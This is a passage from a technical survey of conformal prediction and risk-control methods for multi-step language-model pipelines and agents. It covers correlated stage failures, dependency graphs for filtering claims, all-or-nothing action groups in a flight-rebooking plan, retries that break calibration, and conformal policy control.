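The union bound adds the stages' failure rates, so it overstates the pipeline's failure rate when stages sometimes fail together. If two stages fail at rates p₁ and p₂ and fail together at rate q₁₂, the pipeline fails at a rate of exactly p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂, because p₁ + p₂ counts the shared failures twice.

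Li compared two ways of using this fact after calibration. The direct audit runs both stages on the same labelled cases, counts the cases where either fails, and computes an upper confidence limit on the failure rate. The limit averaged 8.6%, which is 13.7% lower than the union bound's 10%. It also applies to the particular pipelines tested, with 95% confidence, while the union bound holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Because the audit only counts failures, it would work equally well for a pipeline that didn't use conformal prediction.

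The other method keeps the certificates separate. It adds the upper limits for the two stages and subtracts a lower limit on their overlap. The upper limits summed to 10.6% on average, and subtracting the overlap left 9.9%. This was only 0.6% lower than the union bound, because each of the three estimates needs its own margin of error.

Li describes the 0.6% gain as what remains without joint access to the stages. But estimating the overlap still requires pass-or-fail results for both stages on the same cases. With only two stages, anyone with those results could count the failed cases directly and get the 8.6%. The separate version is useful if someone else has certified the overlap, or if a longer pipeline has audits of some pairs of stages but not of the whole.

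Both methods need large audits. In an earlier attempt with 397 audited cases per model on one dataset and 109 on the other, the direct audit gave an average limit of 12.4%, which was worse than assuming nothing about the overlap. The average limit was 8.6% with 3,500 and 1,376 cases. If both stages fail together in only 0.1% of cases, an audit needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one such failure. Even with the larger audits, only seven of the 12 combinations had a limit below 10%.

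### Three or more stages

Extending the two-stage formula to more stages by subtracting the overlap of every pair can give a failure rate that is too low. Suppose three stages all fail in the same 5% of runs. The individual rates add up to 15%, and so do the three pairwise overlaps, so the formula gives a failure rate of zero when the true rate is 5%. It adds these runs three times and subtracts them three times, when they should be counted once.

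Better estimates of how often pairs of stages fail together would not solve this, because pairwise rates don't contain enough information. Li gives two cases in which each of three stages fails in half of the runs and any two fail together in 27%.

| Stages that fail in a run | Runs out of 100, case A | Runs out of 100, case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 4 |
| One | 0 | 69 |
| Two | 69 | 0 |
| Three | 4 | 27 |

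Someone who audited only single stages and pairs of stages could not tell the two cases apart, even though at least one stage fails in 73% of runs in case A and 96% in case B.

A valid bound subtracts the overlaps of only some pairs. The chosen pairs must link all K stages without forming a loop, a structure that mathematicians call a spanning tree. It always has K − 1 pairs, and the bound is

P(at least one step fails) ≤ (p₁ + … + p_K) − (the sum of qᵢⱼ over the pairs in the tree).

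The bound follows from adding the stages one at a time along the links of the tree. Each new stage adds at most the runs in which it fails and the stage it links to does not. The share of such runs is the new stage's failure rate minus the rate at which both stages fail. In Li's example, the bound is 150% − 2 × 27% = 96%. This is the true rate in case B, so no tighter bound can be proved from pairs alone.

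Suppose that, in a 20-step version, all the steps fail together in 0.5% of runs, and each step fails alone in another 0.5%. The true failure rate is 0.5% + 20 × 0.5%, or 10.5%. The union bound gives 20%. A spanning tree subtracts the joint failure rates of 19 pairs, which gives 20% − 19 × 0.5%, or exactly 10.5%. Subtracting the rates for all 190 pairs would give −75%.

The developer can choose the tree with the largest overlaps after seeing the audit data if the confidence limits hold for all pairs at once. Li's experiments had only two stages, so we don't know how much this bound helps a real agent.

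### Why failures coincide

In an early version of Li's experiment, the second stage's labels only renamed the first stage's. The second stage assigned each attack to a technique from a standard catalogue, and every category of traffic corresponded to exactly one technique. Li checked 20,958 cases and found no exceptions. The stages therefore seemed strongly dependent, with an average correlation of 0.78 between their failures, and allowing for this correlation appeared to reduce the estimated risk by 37%.

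More generally, if a detailed label determines a broad one and the prediction sets respect this, every failure on the broad label is also a failure on the detailed one. For example, someone who classifies an animal as a mammal and then as a dog cannot be right about the dog and wrong about the mammal. The resulting correlation comes from the labels and is not evidence about the model. After Li replaced the second task with identifying attack variants, the average correlation fell to 0.30 and the estimated reduction in risk fell to 14%. The correlation was close to zero on one dataset and averaged 0.58 on the other.

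Li then tested whether the remaining correlation came from using the same language model for both stages. On the dataset with the stronger correlation, it was 0.513 with the same model at both stages and 0.509 with different models. When Li shuffled the cases so that the two stages no longer received the same traffic, the correlation fell to 0.006. Some inputs were apparently hard for every model. If this holds more widely, buying components from different suppliers will not make their failures independent.

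When failures tend to coincide, a chain that needs every step to succeed fails less often, but a system that relies on backups fails more often. Li calculates the effect for two stages that each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.30. At least one fails in about 8.3% of cases, compared with 9.75% if they were independent. Both fail in about 1.7%, compared with 0.25%. An agent whose second component exists to catch the first one's mistakes would therefore miss almost seven times as many as it would if the failures were independent.

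### Calibrated steps in an uncalibrated run

Many agents have no conformal certificates, only a confidence score for each step. Developers sometimes multiply these scores to estimate the chance that the run will succeed. This can fail even when the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, steps given a confidence of 70% succeed 70% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives an example in which two steps depend on the same toss of a fair coin, and the agent correctly gives each a confidence of 50%. The product is 25%, but the run succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails.

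The product would be exact if each factor were the probability of success given that all earlier steps had succeeded, as in the chain rule. The paper measures how far this conditional probability qₖ differs from the ordinary success rate pₖ:

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − R)/R).

Here R is the probability that all steps before step k succeeded, and ρₖ is the correlation between that event and the success of step k. With pₖ = 0.9 and ρₖ = 0.1, the difference is 0.01 when R is 0.9, but about 0.046 when R has fallen to 0.3. The same weak dependence therefore has a larger effect late in a run. The sum of the differences is an upper bound on the total error of the product, but in a typical 20-step case this bound exceeds 1, and is therefore useless, once the correlations reach about 0.13.

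Another way to make the product exact is to count a step as successful only if the run can still reach its goal afterwards. The run then succeeds exactly when every step does, and in the coin example step 1 no longer counts as successful when it makes step 2 fail. But nobody can observe this label while the agent is working, and estimating it is as hard as estimating whether the run will succeed.

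The paper's measurements suggest that step outcomes tend to be positively related. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, both tested models were more likely to succeed at a step if the earlier steps had succeeded. Multiplying the steps' ordinary success rates therefore underestimated how often runs stayed free of errors, at every length beyond a few steps. Chains of questions gave weaker evidence, with a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions. Positive dependence would make the union bound conservative for such agents, but a developer would need to measure the dependence before relying on it.

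A separate experiment tested whether an agent can estimate its own chance of success during a run. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from 2024, answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents. At each of up to six steps, it stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. Its estimates were on average 16.6 percentage points too low at the first step and 32.0 points too high at the sixth, though only 15 runs reached the sixth step and most of them failed.

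Pooling all the steps hid much of this pattern, because estimates that were too low at early steps offset those that were too high at later ones. Adjusting the estimates on the pooled data reduced the average calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028, but the error at one step was still 0.26. A simple model that used only the step number had an error of 0.046, smaller than that of the agent's unadjusted estimates.

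The bounds in this section treat a run as failed as soon as one step fails, but agents can often retry a search or correct a plan. If failed steps can be repaired, the union bound overstates the risk to the run. Whether a mistake can be repaired also matters when deciding whether to stop before the next action. An agent might be as likely to open the wrong file as to email the wrong person, but it can undo only the first mistake. A limit on the probability of failure is therefore not enough to make this decision, and the paper recommends comparing the expected outcomes of intervening and continuing.

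## What a dependency graph must encode

Unlike CROP and the whole-run methods, the ancestor-closed filter needs a dependency graph. How well it works depends on what the edges mean and how reliably a model can draw them. Rubin-Toles and colleagues define formal conditions for graphs of mathematical reasoning. Most derivations can meet these conditions, but an agent's actions can violate all of them.

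### The formal conditions

A claim's ancestors must be enough to support it. More exactly, if an ancestor-closed set of claims has at least one coherently factual order, then every order that respects the edges must be coherently factual. In the garden answer, the fence cost depends only on the sides, so it can come before or after the diagonal.

The graph must also ensure that if an ancestor-closed set of claims has no coherently factual order, adding claims can't give it one. This rule doesn't apply to a set that only lacks a premise, even though adding the premise would repair it. A valid graph has an edge from the missing premise to the claim that needs it, so the set isn't ancestor-closed.

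Both conditions rest on the assumption that if a claim is deducible from some list of claims, it is also deducible from any coherently factual list that contains them all. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Ordinary deduction has it; for example, a theorem still follows from its axioms after someone proves another theorem. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), which applies conformal filtering to scientific text, makes the same assumption.

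In a proof by contradiction, some claims hold only under an assumption that the proof later rejects. Hittesdorf and colleagues illustrate dependence with the proof that √2 is irrational, where the claim that p² is even relies on the earlier claim that p² = 2q². No positive whole numbers satisfy that equation, so an annotator who read it as a plain statement of fact would have to reject it, and the proof would fail too. To avoid this, the claim can include its assumption ("if √2 = p/q, then p² = 2q²"), or the graph can mark which claims hold only under a temporary assumption.

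### Ideal and approximate graphs

An ideal deducibility graph has an extra node that stands for the question and the ground truth. Someone with perfect knowledge could build the graph outwards from this node in layers, each adding the claims that have just become deducible. In the garden answer, the sides come first, then the diagonal and the fence cost, then the cable cost, then the total. Claims that never become deducible stay unconnected to the ground truth.

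The algorithm in Rubin-Toles and colleagues' appendix mistakenly draws edges to a claim only from the layer just before it, so it would omit the edge from the fence cost in the second layer to the total in the fourth. A filter could then keep the total but remove the fence cost. Drawing an edge from every claim in the supporting set would fix this.

Nobody has perfect knowledge, so the method uses approximate deducibility graphs. These have no ground-truth node, and they may include unnecessary edges as long as they meet the two conditions on graphs.

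If a model writes every premise before its conclusion, a simple chain in the order of writing satisfies both conditions, whatever the subject. The only ancestor-closed sets are then initial stretches of the text, as in CROP. A valid graph can therefore force the filter to delete far more than necessary.

### Claims with more than one line of support

An ordinary graph cannot express that either of two claims is enough to support a third. Suppose a model gives two separate reasons that the diagonal is 13 m. Claim a is a calculation using Pythagoras' theorem, and claim b is that 5, 12 and 13 are the sides of a well-known right triangle. If the graph has edges from both a and b to the conclusion, the filter deletes the conclusion unless it keeps both claims. If the graph has an edge only from a, the filter deletes the conclusion whenever it deletes a, even if it keeps b.

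A directed hypergraph solves this because each of its edges starts from a set of claims. One edge can run from {a} to the diagonal and another from {b}, and the diagonal stays if either set survives. Suppose a has a risk of 0.5, b has 0.2 and the diagonal has 0.1. Two ordinary edges would require both a and b, so the diagonal would enter at a threshold of 0.5, but with two hyperedges it enters at 0.2, along with b. Loosening the threshold still only adds claims to the candidate sets, so calibration could proceed as before.

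Rubin-Toles and colleagues mention the problem but keep to ordinary graphs, in which either edge alone counts as ideal. This choice doesn't affect the guarantee, but it can reduce retention.

### Recording mistaken use

The ideal graph is weak because it records valid support and so need not connect wrong claims. In the garden answer with the 17 m diagonal, the 51-dollar cable cost cannot be deduced from anything true, so the graph can leave it unconnected. The first failure then comes at a threshold of 0.2, as it does when a filter judges each claim alone, instead of 0.4.

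GPT-4o was prompted to include such edges, and half of the graphs with any wrong claims had edges between those claims. On 10 MATH problems, Rubin-Toles and colleagues found these graphs more useful than ideal graphs made by hand. The sample is tiny, but the example makes the reason clear. Filtering requires a record of what each claim was built on, even when that step was a mistake.

### Extra edges and missing edges

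An unnecessary edge lowers retention. If GPT-4o wrongly made the fence cost depend on the diagonal, which has a risk of 0.4, a cut-off of 0.35 would remove both and leave only the sides. A missing edge is worse because it can let a claim stay in the output without the claims that support it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore prefer extra edges to missing ones.

Similar errors arise when a developer traces the effects of a faulty memory in an agent. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) warns that incomplete records leave some contaminated steps undetected, and false links make the agent discard sound steps.

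The theorem's lower bound holds even with missing edges if annotators judge whole sets of claims, but silver labels rely on the graph being correct. Suppose the graph lacks the edge from the diagonal's length to the cable cost. A filter might then keep the 39-dollar price without the length. The silver label for the price is positive because 39 dollars is correct, and the price has no missing ancestor in the graph, so the output counts as a success even though it omits the length on which the price depends.

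Without any edges, each silver label records only whether a claim is true by itself, and the method becomes Mohri and Hashimoto's filter. It would still meet its target according to its own labels, but those labels would no longer measure coherence. Hittesdorf and colleagues' definition also depends on the graph, because it counts a claim as coherently factual if the claim and all its ancestors in the graph are correct. To find missing edges, someone has to read a sample of filtered outputs without the graph, as Rubin-Toles and colleagues did for MATH.

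### Chains, biographies and long answers

A chain has many unnecessary edges when the reasoning branches, which explains why it generally kept fewer claims than GPT-4o's graphs on MATH. It did better on FELM, where many problems are solved in a single sequence of steps. In one, a bus carries 84 passengers, with five men to every nine women, and 20 women get off. The model adds the two parts of the ratio to get 14 units, divides 84 by 14 to get 6 passengers per unit, finds that 54 passengers are women, and subtracts 20 to leave 34. Each step uses the one before, so a chain has no unnecessary edges. The claim-by-claim filter deleted the first step but kept the division by 14, which depends on it.

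At the other extreme, the claims in most biographies don't support one another, so the sensible graph has no edges. GPT-4o's graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained cycles, which would mean that neither of two facts could enter the output until the other had.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also report that GPT-4o struggled with long answers, though they give no figures. They checked the first 10 graphs from each model against graphs made by hand. GPT-4o's needed an average of 1.8 edits to match, and all 10 met the formal conditions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's needed an average of 10.7 edits, and only four met the conditions. Some of Llama's graphs contained cycles, and the researchers replaced those with chains. Because they checked only 10 graphs per model, GPT-4o's true rate of valid graphs could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence.

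### Recovering premises in mathematics

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models find each step's premises, defined as the smallest set of earlier steps from which someone could verify that step. On GSM8K, GPT-4o found 94.4% of the true premise links (recall), and 85.9% of the links it proposed were right (precision). On the harder MATH problems, recall was 89.8% and precision was 69.4%.

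The reference answers came from another model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 of its premise annotations by hand and disagreed with four, usually because the model had listed an extra premise.

GPT-4o's errors were thus mostly of the less harmful kind. But even with a recall of about 90% for single links, a model that finds each link independently would find all the links in an eight-link answer only about 43% of the time.

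A filter uses each claim's complete set of ancestors, so these rates don't directly measure the filter's quality. Mukherjee and colleagues also asked models about one pair of steps at a time, and found that the models often marked an indirect premise as a direct one. This lowers precision but would not change what an ancestor-closed filter keeps. If the total depends on the cable cost and the cable cost depends on the diagonal, an extra edge from the diagonal to the total adds no new requirement. A missing edge can also be harmless if another path connects the same two claims.

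When steps are calculations, their dependencies can be checked with less reliance on a model's judgement. *DAG-Math* (2025) treats a solution as a program, so one step depends on another if its code uses the other's variable. The recorded links matched the code in 49 of 50 problems sampled from a benchmark of annotated solutions. This check would not capture a definition or an argument in words.

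*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) tests whether the claims beneath a statement support it, meaning that they jointly imply it and each is necessary. All three model judges found this structure more often in GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs than in those of the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B, but they also found more overlapping claims in Sol's graphs. A person would still have to check these judgments.

### Long reasoning with corrections

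Recent reasoning models often try an approach, express doubt about it and start again. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting traces with 14 kinds of edge. One kind runs from a premise to its result, another from a plan to the step that carries it out, and another from a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it.

Only some of these edges mean that one step depends on another. In one trace, a model miscalculates the molecular weight of a chemical group and then corrects it to 45. If a filter treated the correction as dependent on the mistake, it could keep the right value only by also keeping the wrong one. A graph for filtering therefore has to leave out edges that link a correction to the mistake it fixes.

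People can draw these graphs consistently. Pairs of annotators reached an agreement of 0.92 on the edges and their labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.646. It had to find each link and choose the right label from 14, so this score isn't comparable with Mukherjee and colleagues' results.

The traces are also much longer. QwQ-32B's solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, had an average of 456 nodes. A graph of that size has about 104,000 possible pairs of nodes, compared with 66 pairs for an answer with 12 claims.

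In the automatically annotated traces, 79.6% of the errors had no path to the final answer. This favours a graph over a rule that stops at the first error, because much of what follows an abandoned attempt may be sound. But the figure depends on the accuracy of the graphs, because a missing edge can make an error look unused when it wasn't.

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues also compared their edges with a causal measure, the change in the probabilities of a later step's words when an earlier step is hidden from the model. For QwQ-32B on AIME, this measure predicted the edges no better than choosing the nearest earlier steps. A graph of the text thus shows what supports a claim for a reader, which is the right relation for filtering text, but it may not show how the output would have changed if the model had never written a given step.

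### Recovering links in agent traces

In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) built graphs of how web-search agents use what they find. An edge runs from one search to another if the results of the first visibly helped form the second. A program extracted the searches, and a language model then looked for the sources of one search at a time. Measured against 100 graphs checked by people, the method with GPT-5.2 had an average precision of 89.5% and a recall of 85.2%.

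When GPT-5.2 received a whole trace and had to produce the complete graph at once, recall was only 3.9%, compared with 89.3% for the staged method. Both figures cover only the 50 traces from BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions. Length seems to matter a great deal, since recall was 32.6% for the agent with the shortest searches and 0.6% for the one with the longest.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also asked for the whole graph in one response, and Wang and colleagues used a similar prompt. GPT-4o's trouble with long answers may therefore come partly from this way of prompting. Building the graph one step at a time might help, but results from web searches may not carry over to proofs.

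Overall scores can hide weak results on the edges that matter most. SearchAtlas had a recall of 97.9% on links between a search and the part of the question it addressed, partly because a program could match the words. Its recall was 79.1% on links that carry evidence from one search to another or to the answer.

Causes of failure are harder to recover. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) compared automatically generated graphs of how errors lead to one another in agent traces against graphs that experts had agreed on. The agreement scores for the two strictest kinds of edge were only 20.1 and 36.2, and the experts also found the task difficult.

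Implicit premises are particularly hard to find. *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (2026) tested whether models could find the earlier decisions that a design decision depends on. Two simple text-matching baselines found a little over half of the stated premises but only 2 of the 16 implicit ones. Language models did better, with a best F1 of 0.799, but 17 of the 18 configurations still found implicit premises less often than stated ones.

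*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) suggests grading each edge by the evidence for it. An edge is observed if the trace shows the access it represents, declared if extra logging records that access, and inferred if it follows only from an assumption. Even an observed edge shows only that two steps touched the same resource, not that the later step relied on the earlier one.

Zhao also tested whether the edges help predict failed runs. He compared the recovered graphs with rewired versions in which each step had the same number of dependencies, but on different earlier steps. After correction for multiple tests, the recovered graphs did not predict failure detectably better than the rewired ones on any of six datasets. The test was limited because rewiring could not change two of the four features the predictor used. Still, a gain from adding a graph may come from the number of edges rather than from which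 steps they connect.

### Four relations in a plan

A short invented plan shows what edges between actions would have to record. The conclusions about it are arguments and not experimental results. An agent has to move a traveller to a new flight, with a budget of 500 dollars. The company's system allows each traveller only one active booking, so the agent plans to:

1. find a flight
2. check the budget
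3. cancel the old booking
4. book the new flight
5. send the confirmation.

Data flow is the easiest relation to see. The budget check uses the fare from the search, the new booking uses the flight number, and the confirmation uses the booking reference. *AgentTrails* (2026) looks for data flow by adding an edge when a later tool call explicitly refers to something from an earlier one. The edge doesn't show how serious an error in that data would be, since the data could be a seat preference or the passenger's name.

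Preconditions on the state of the world may leave no such reference. The new booking depends on the cancellation because the system allows only one booking, yet no data pass between the two steps. It also depends on the fare and seat still being available. Zhao similarly describes an agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes in between, the run fails even though every step ran in order. Under an ancestor-closed filter, the search would still count as present and correct, even though it no longer supports the booking. The edge would need an expiry time, or the agent would have to check again. *Atomix* (2026), a system for running agents' tool calls, aborts and retries when information has gone stale.

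The branch an agent should take depends on the result of an earlier step. If the fare is 400 dollars, the agent should cancel and rebook, but if the fare is 600 dollars, the agent should keep the old booking and ask for approval. Suppose the agent correctly finds that 600 dollars is over budget and cancels anyway. Every ancestor of the cancellation is present and correct, so the graph shows no error. To catch it, the edge from the check to the cancellation must record both that the check took place and that the fare was within budget.

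Existing lists of edge types cover part of what the graph must encode. *CockpitHAT* (2026) links steps that refer to an earlier item, carry out a plan, use a tool's output or receive control from another step. *ASCon* (2026) has edges for content, for goals or context, and for feedback. Both lists are meant to help find the step that caused a failure. A broad notion of dependence is useful for that, but certifying a plan requires knowing which conditions must hold before each action.

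The remaining relation is between an action and the earlier facts it undoes. The traveller has a seat on the old flight until the cancellation. The cancellation may be a correct step, but adding it removes the support for something that was true. This breaks the monotonicity assumption, which holds for theorems because a new theorem doesn't change the old ones.

### A valid part of the plan with no booking

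Suppose the five steps have risk scores of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, in order. The edges are 1→2, 1→4, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→5. The ancestor-closed filter produces these candidates:

| Threshold | Steps kept | Traveller's position | Steps kept if 3 and 4 form a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | Old booking | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1, 2 | Old booking | 1, 2 |
| 0.2 | 1, 2, 3 | No booking | 1, 2 |
| 0.4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | New booking, confirmed | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

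At a threshold of 0.2, every step has all its ancestors, but the traveller has no flight. Adding the next step fixes this, which breaks the rule that adding steps can never repair a flawed set. Stopping before the first action with a risk above 0.2 would also leave the traveller without a flight.

A graph can also fail the condition that its steps can run in any order the edges allow. Suppose the system allowed two bookings, and the graph had no edge between cancelling and booking. If the cancellation request identified the booking only as the traveller's latest, it would remove the old booking if it ran first and the new one if it ran second. The graph would need an edge to fix the order, although neither step uses the other's output.

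The effect on the guarantee depends on how annotators label the candidates. If they judge the outcome for the traveller, calibration records a failure at 0.2. The lower bound still holds, but the cut-off is stricter than necessary for a plan that works when complete. If they check only whether each step is valid given its ancestors, the candidate with no booking counts as a success. The method could then meet its promised rate while certifying plans that leave travellers stranded.

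### Actions that stand or fall together

The solution for this plan is to group cancelling and booking, so that every candidate contains both or neither. Each step then depends on the other, which would require edges in both directions. A graph without cycles can't contain both edges, but we can merge the two steps into one node with their combined ancestors. If we give the group the higher of the two risks, 0.4, the filter produces the candidates in the last column of the table. They still grow with the threshold, and none leaves the traveller without a booking.

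Any step between the cancellation and the booking must join their group. If the agent had to wait for a refund before booking, the refund step would depend on the cancellation and the booking would depend on the refund step, so leaving that step outside the group would create a cycle. The confirmation message can stay outside because the traveller has a flight without it.

Approving or rejecting all five steps together needs no graph, but a rejection also blocks the search and the budget check, which do no harm by themselves. Reversing the order is another option if the system allows two bookings. The worst partial result is then a double booking, which costs money but doesn't strand anyone.

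We can't always tell from past runs which steps form a group. In successful runs a new booking follows a cancellation, but an ordinary edge between the two steps would produce the same pattern. Someone has to specify that a cancellation without a new booking is unacceptable, or label enough interrupted runs to show it.

Choosing both steps also doesn't ensure that both succeed, since the airline might accept the cancellation and then sell the last seat to someone else. Database designers face the same problem and use transactions, which either complete in full or leave no effect. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to agents. A run takes lasting effect only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves specified facts. Otherwise, the system reverses its effects or compensates for them. *Cordon* (2026) holds back external effects until the whole task passes a check, then releases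 the approved ones. Neither mechanism replaces calibration, because treating steps as a group doesn't measure how often they will all succeed.

Actions outside a database can't always be reversed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensating action needs its own permissions, has its own dependencies and can fail. Rebooking the old flight may cost more, or the flight may be full. An action may also have taken effect even though it returned an error, so an agent that retries a failed request could book two seats. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a language model choosing the compensating action may invent the action or its inputs.

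A safer plan is to reserve the new seat without paying, cancel the old booking, and then confirm the reservation. If the seat can't be reserved, the traveller still has the old flight. The reservation could still expire after the cancellation, so the agent should cancel only when enough time remains to confirm.

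## Whether past runs still resemble the run being certified

Every guarantee described so far assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable. Dependence between the steps of a run doesn't break this assumption, even when an agent changes its own surroundings. The assumption fails when new runs differ systematically from the calibration runs, which can happen in four ways.

| What changes | Example | When whole-run calibration still holds |
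|---|---|---|
| Tools, users or data | An airline replaces its booking system | Only if the calibration runs come from after the change |
| The safeguard's effect on the run | The system rejects a step and has the agent try again | If the safeguard only cuts runs short, or worked the same way during calibration |
| The agent's policy | A developer retrains the agent on its recent runs | Only if the developer freezes the new agent and calibrates again |
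| An attacker's choices | Someone writes a web page to mislead the agent | Only if the calibration runs contain the same mix of attacks |

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It can change without retraining, for example if the agent keeps notes from one run to the next.

### Retrying until an attempt passes

The truncation argument, which lets a safeguard cut a run short without losing its guarantee, doesn't cover further attempts.

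Suppose a rule accepts half of all attempts, and 5% of all attempts are wrong ones that it accepts. This meets a target of α = 0.05, because a rejected attempt has a loss of 0. The developer then lets the agent retry until the rule accepts something. If the attempts are independent and always have these rates, the share of final results that are wrong is

0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5² × 0.05 + … = 0.05/0.5 = 10%.

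A single retry raises the rate to 7.5%. With more retries, it approaches 10%, which is the error rate among accepted attempts. A method that controls this error rate, such as Bai and Jin's, would therefore seem to solve the problem.

With unlimited retries, the error rate stays at 10% only if all tasks are equally hard. Suppose half the tasks are easy. The rule accepts 90% of attempts at them, and 2% of all attempts at them are wrong but accepted. For the hard half, the rule accepts only 10% of attempts, and 8% of all attempts are wrong but accepted. The averages are still 50% and 5%, so the error rate among accepted first attempts is still 10%. But after unlimited retries, 2/90 of the easy tasks and 8/10 of the hard ones end in a wrong result, which is 41% overall. The rate rises because every hard task is retried until an answer passes, whereas without retries the rule would have rejected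 most attempts at hard tasks.

One solution is to treat the whole series of attempts as a single example. The developer records several attempts at each calibration task and works out which one the rule would return at each threshold. But the loss can then fall as the threshold loosens. If the first attempt is right with a risk score of 0.3 and the second is wrong with a score of 0.2, a threshold of 0.2 returns the wrong attempt and a threshold of 0.3 returns the right one. Ordinary conformal risk control doesn't cover such a loss, so the developer would have to replace the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one, or fix the threshold and test the complete loop on new tasks.

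### A method that rewrites rejected steps

Scientific Feasibility Control, which Mo, Tan and Zhang present in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, uses a loop of this kind. A language model writes a solution, and a validator scores each sentence's risk of violating scientific laws, using pattern matching, a language model's judgement and consistency checks. The system keeps the sentences before the first one whose risk exceeds a cut-off and has the model continue from them. Problems took an average of 2.16 attempts.

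Mo and colleagues claim that the final filtered output is valid with probability at least 1 − α, however the system builds its dependency graph. Their proof starts with exchangeable pairs of questions and outputs and shows that adding a graph to each pair keeps them exchangeable, because the graph is a fixed function of the pair. This is correct, but it covers only the construction of the graph. The branching happens earlier, while the system produces the output, and they assume without proof that those outputs are exchangeable.

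Whether past runs resemble the run being certified depends on the calibration data, and Mo and colleagues don't specify whether their calibration outputs went through the branching loop. The guarantee holds if every output went through the loop with the same cut-off, because each complete loop is then one example. It doesn't hold if the outputs came from single attempts. The loop also needs its own fixed cut-off, separate from the one that calibration chooses for the final filter. Otherwise, each change to the cut-off would also change the calibration outputs.

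A second theorem in the paper states that everything before the first detected violation is sound. This follows only if the validator never misses an error. A missed error would become part of the "verified" text that every later attempt builds on.

On PhyX, a set of physics problems, scientific validity was 91.7% against a target of 90%, compared with 87.1% for filtering finished answers. Thermodynamics problems needed the most attempts (2.8 on average) and had the lowest validity (89.4%), though both could be because those problems are harder. The results also contain inconsistencies, such as an accuracy on mechanics problems of 52.3% in the text and 54.4% in a table.

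### When the threshold changes the agent's behaviour

A calibrated threshold can change later runs even without retries, if the agent acts differently because of it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for controllers of physical systems. Such a controller relies on an imperfect model of the system and allows a margin for the model's error. The developer calibrates the margin on past runs, but the new margin makes the controller choose different inputs, for which the model may be less accurate.

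In their example, a quantity x has to stay at or above zero. A positive input lowers x, but the model predicts that it raises x. All the calibration runs use a constant negative input, so x rises and every run is safe. The controller with the calibrated margin then applies a large positive input as a precaution whenever x is close to zero, which pushes x below zero.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose updating the controller in rounds. Each round uses new calibration runs from the current controller, and a budget limits how much the model's error can grow with the next update. To set the budget, they analyse how sensitive the system's path is to a change in the controller. That analysis would be much harder for an agent that acts through a language model.

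### Calibrating the policy itself

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) applies when a developer changes the policy on purpose. It relies on the developer knowing how likely each policy is to choose an action, even though the developer can't predict how the world will respond to it. Data from an old policy can therefore provide evidence about a new one. If the new policy is three times as likely to take some action, each past case of that action counts three times.

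The method needs a safe policy π₀ and a new policy π that performs better but may be less safe. It limits the ratio between them with a cap β:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π(a | x), β π₀(a | x)).

Here a is an action, x is the situation, and ∝ means that the method rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose an agent handles refund requests. Under the safe policy, it passes 80% of them to a person and pays 20% automatically, while under the new policy it passes on 20% and pays 80%. At β = 1, both actions have a capped value of 0.2, so the agent passes on half the requests and pays the other half. Setting β = 0.25 gives the safe policy, and β = 4 gives the new one.

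The method chooses β by starting from the safe end and trying larger values until the estimated risk exceeds α. It searches in this direction because the risk may rise and fall as β grows. Each estimate includes one imaginary future case with the largest possible loss and the largest possible weight.

Suppose in 100 cases from the safe policy, the agent paid 20 requests automatically and two of those payments were wrong, while none of the requests it passed on led to an error. At β = 1, each automatic payment has a weight of 2.5, because its probability rises from 20% to 50%. The two errors then count as five, which gives an estimate of 5%. Including the imaginary case raises the estimate to 7.5/102.5, or about 7.3%. For α = 0.05, the method would stop at a β of about 0.51, where the agent pays about 34% of requests automatically.

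In use, the system can draw an action from the new policy, accept it with a probability that depends on the ratio, and draw again after a rejection. Retrying is harmless here because the acceptance probability depends only on the two policies, so the final actions follow exactly the distribution that the method calibrated.

### The guarantee and the safe baseline

The expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

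α + max(α, B − α) ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case is replaced with another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 11.8%.

After several rounds of updates, the theorem requires weights that account for every order in which the data could have arrived. The number of orders grows too fast to compute these weights exactly, so Prinster and colleagues used approximate weights in their experiments. The theorem doesn't cover these approximations.

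The method also requires the true risk of the starting policy, π₀, to be at most α already. Prinster and colleagues describe this as a mild condition, since any existing policy qualifies if α is set high enough. But a developer whose current agent fails in 10% of runs can't use the method to guarantee a failure rate of at most 5%. π₀ must also sometimes take the actions that the new policy would often take. For example, records from an agent that never pays refunds contain no evidence about how often its payments would be wrong. The mix of requests has to stay the same too, because the method corrects for changes to the policy but not for new users or tools.

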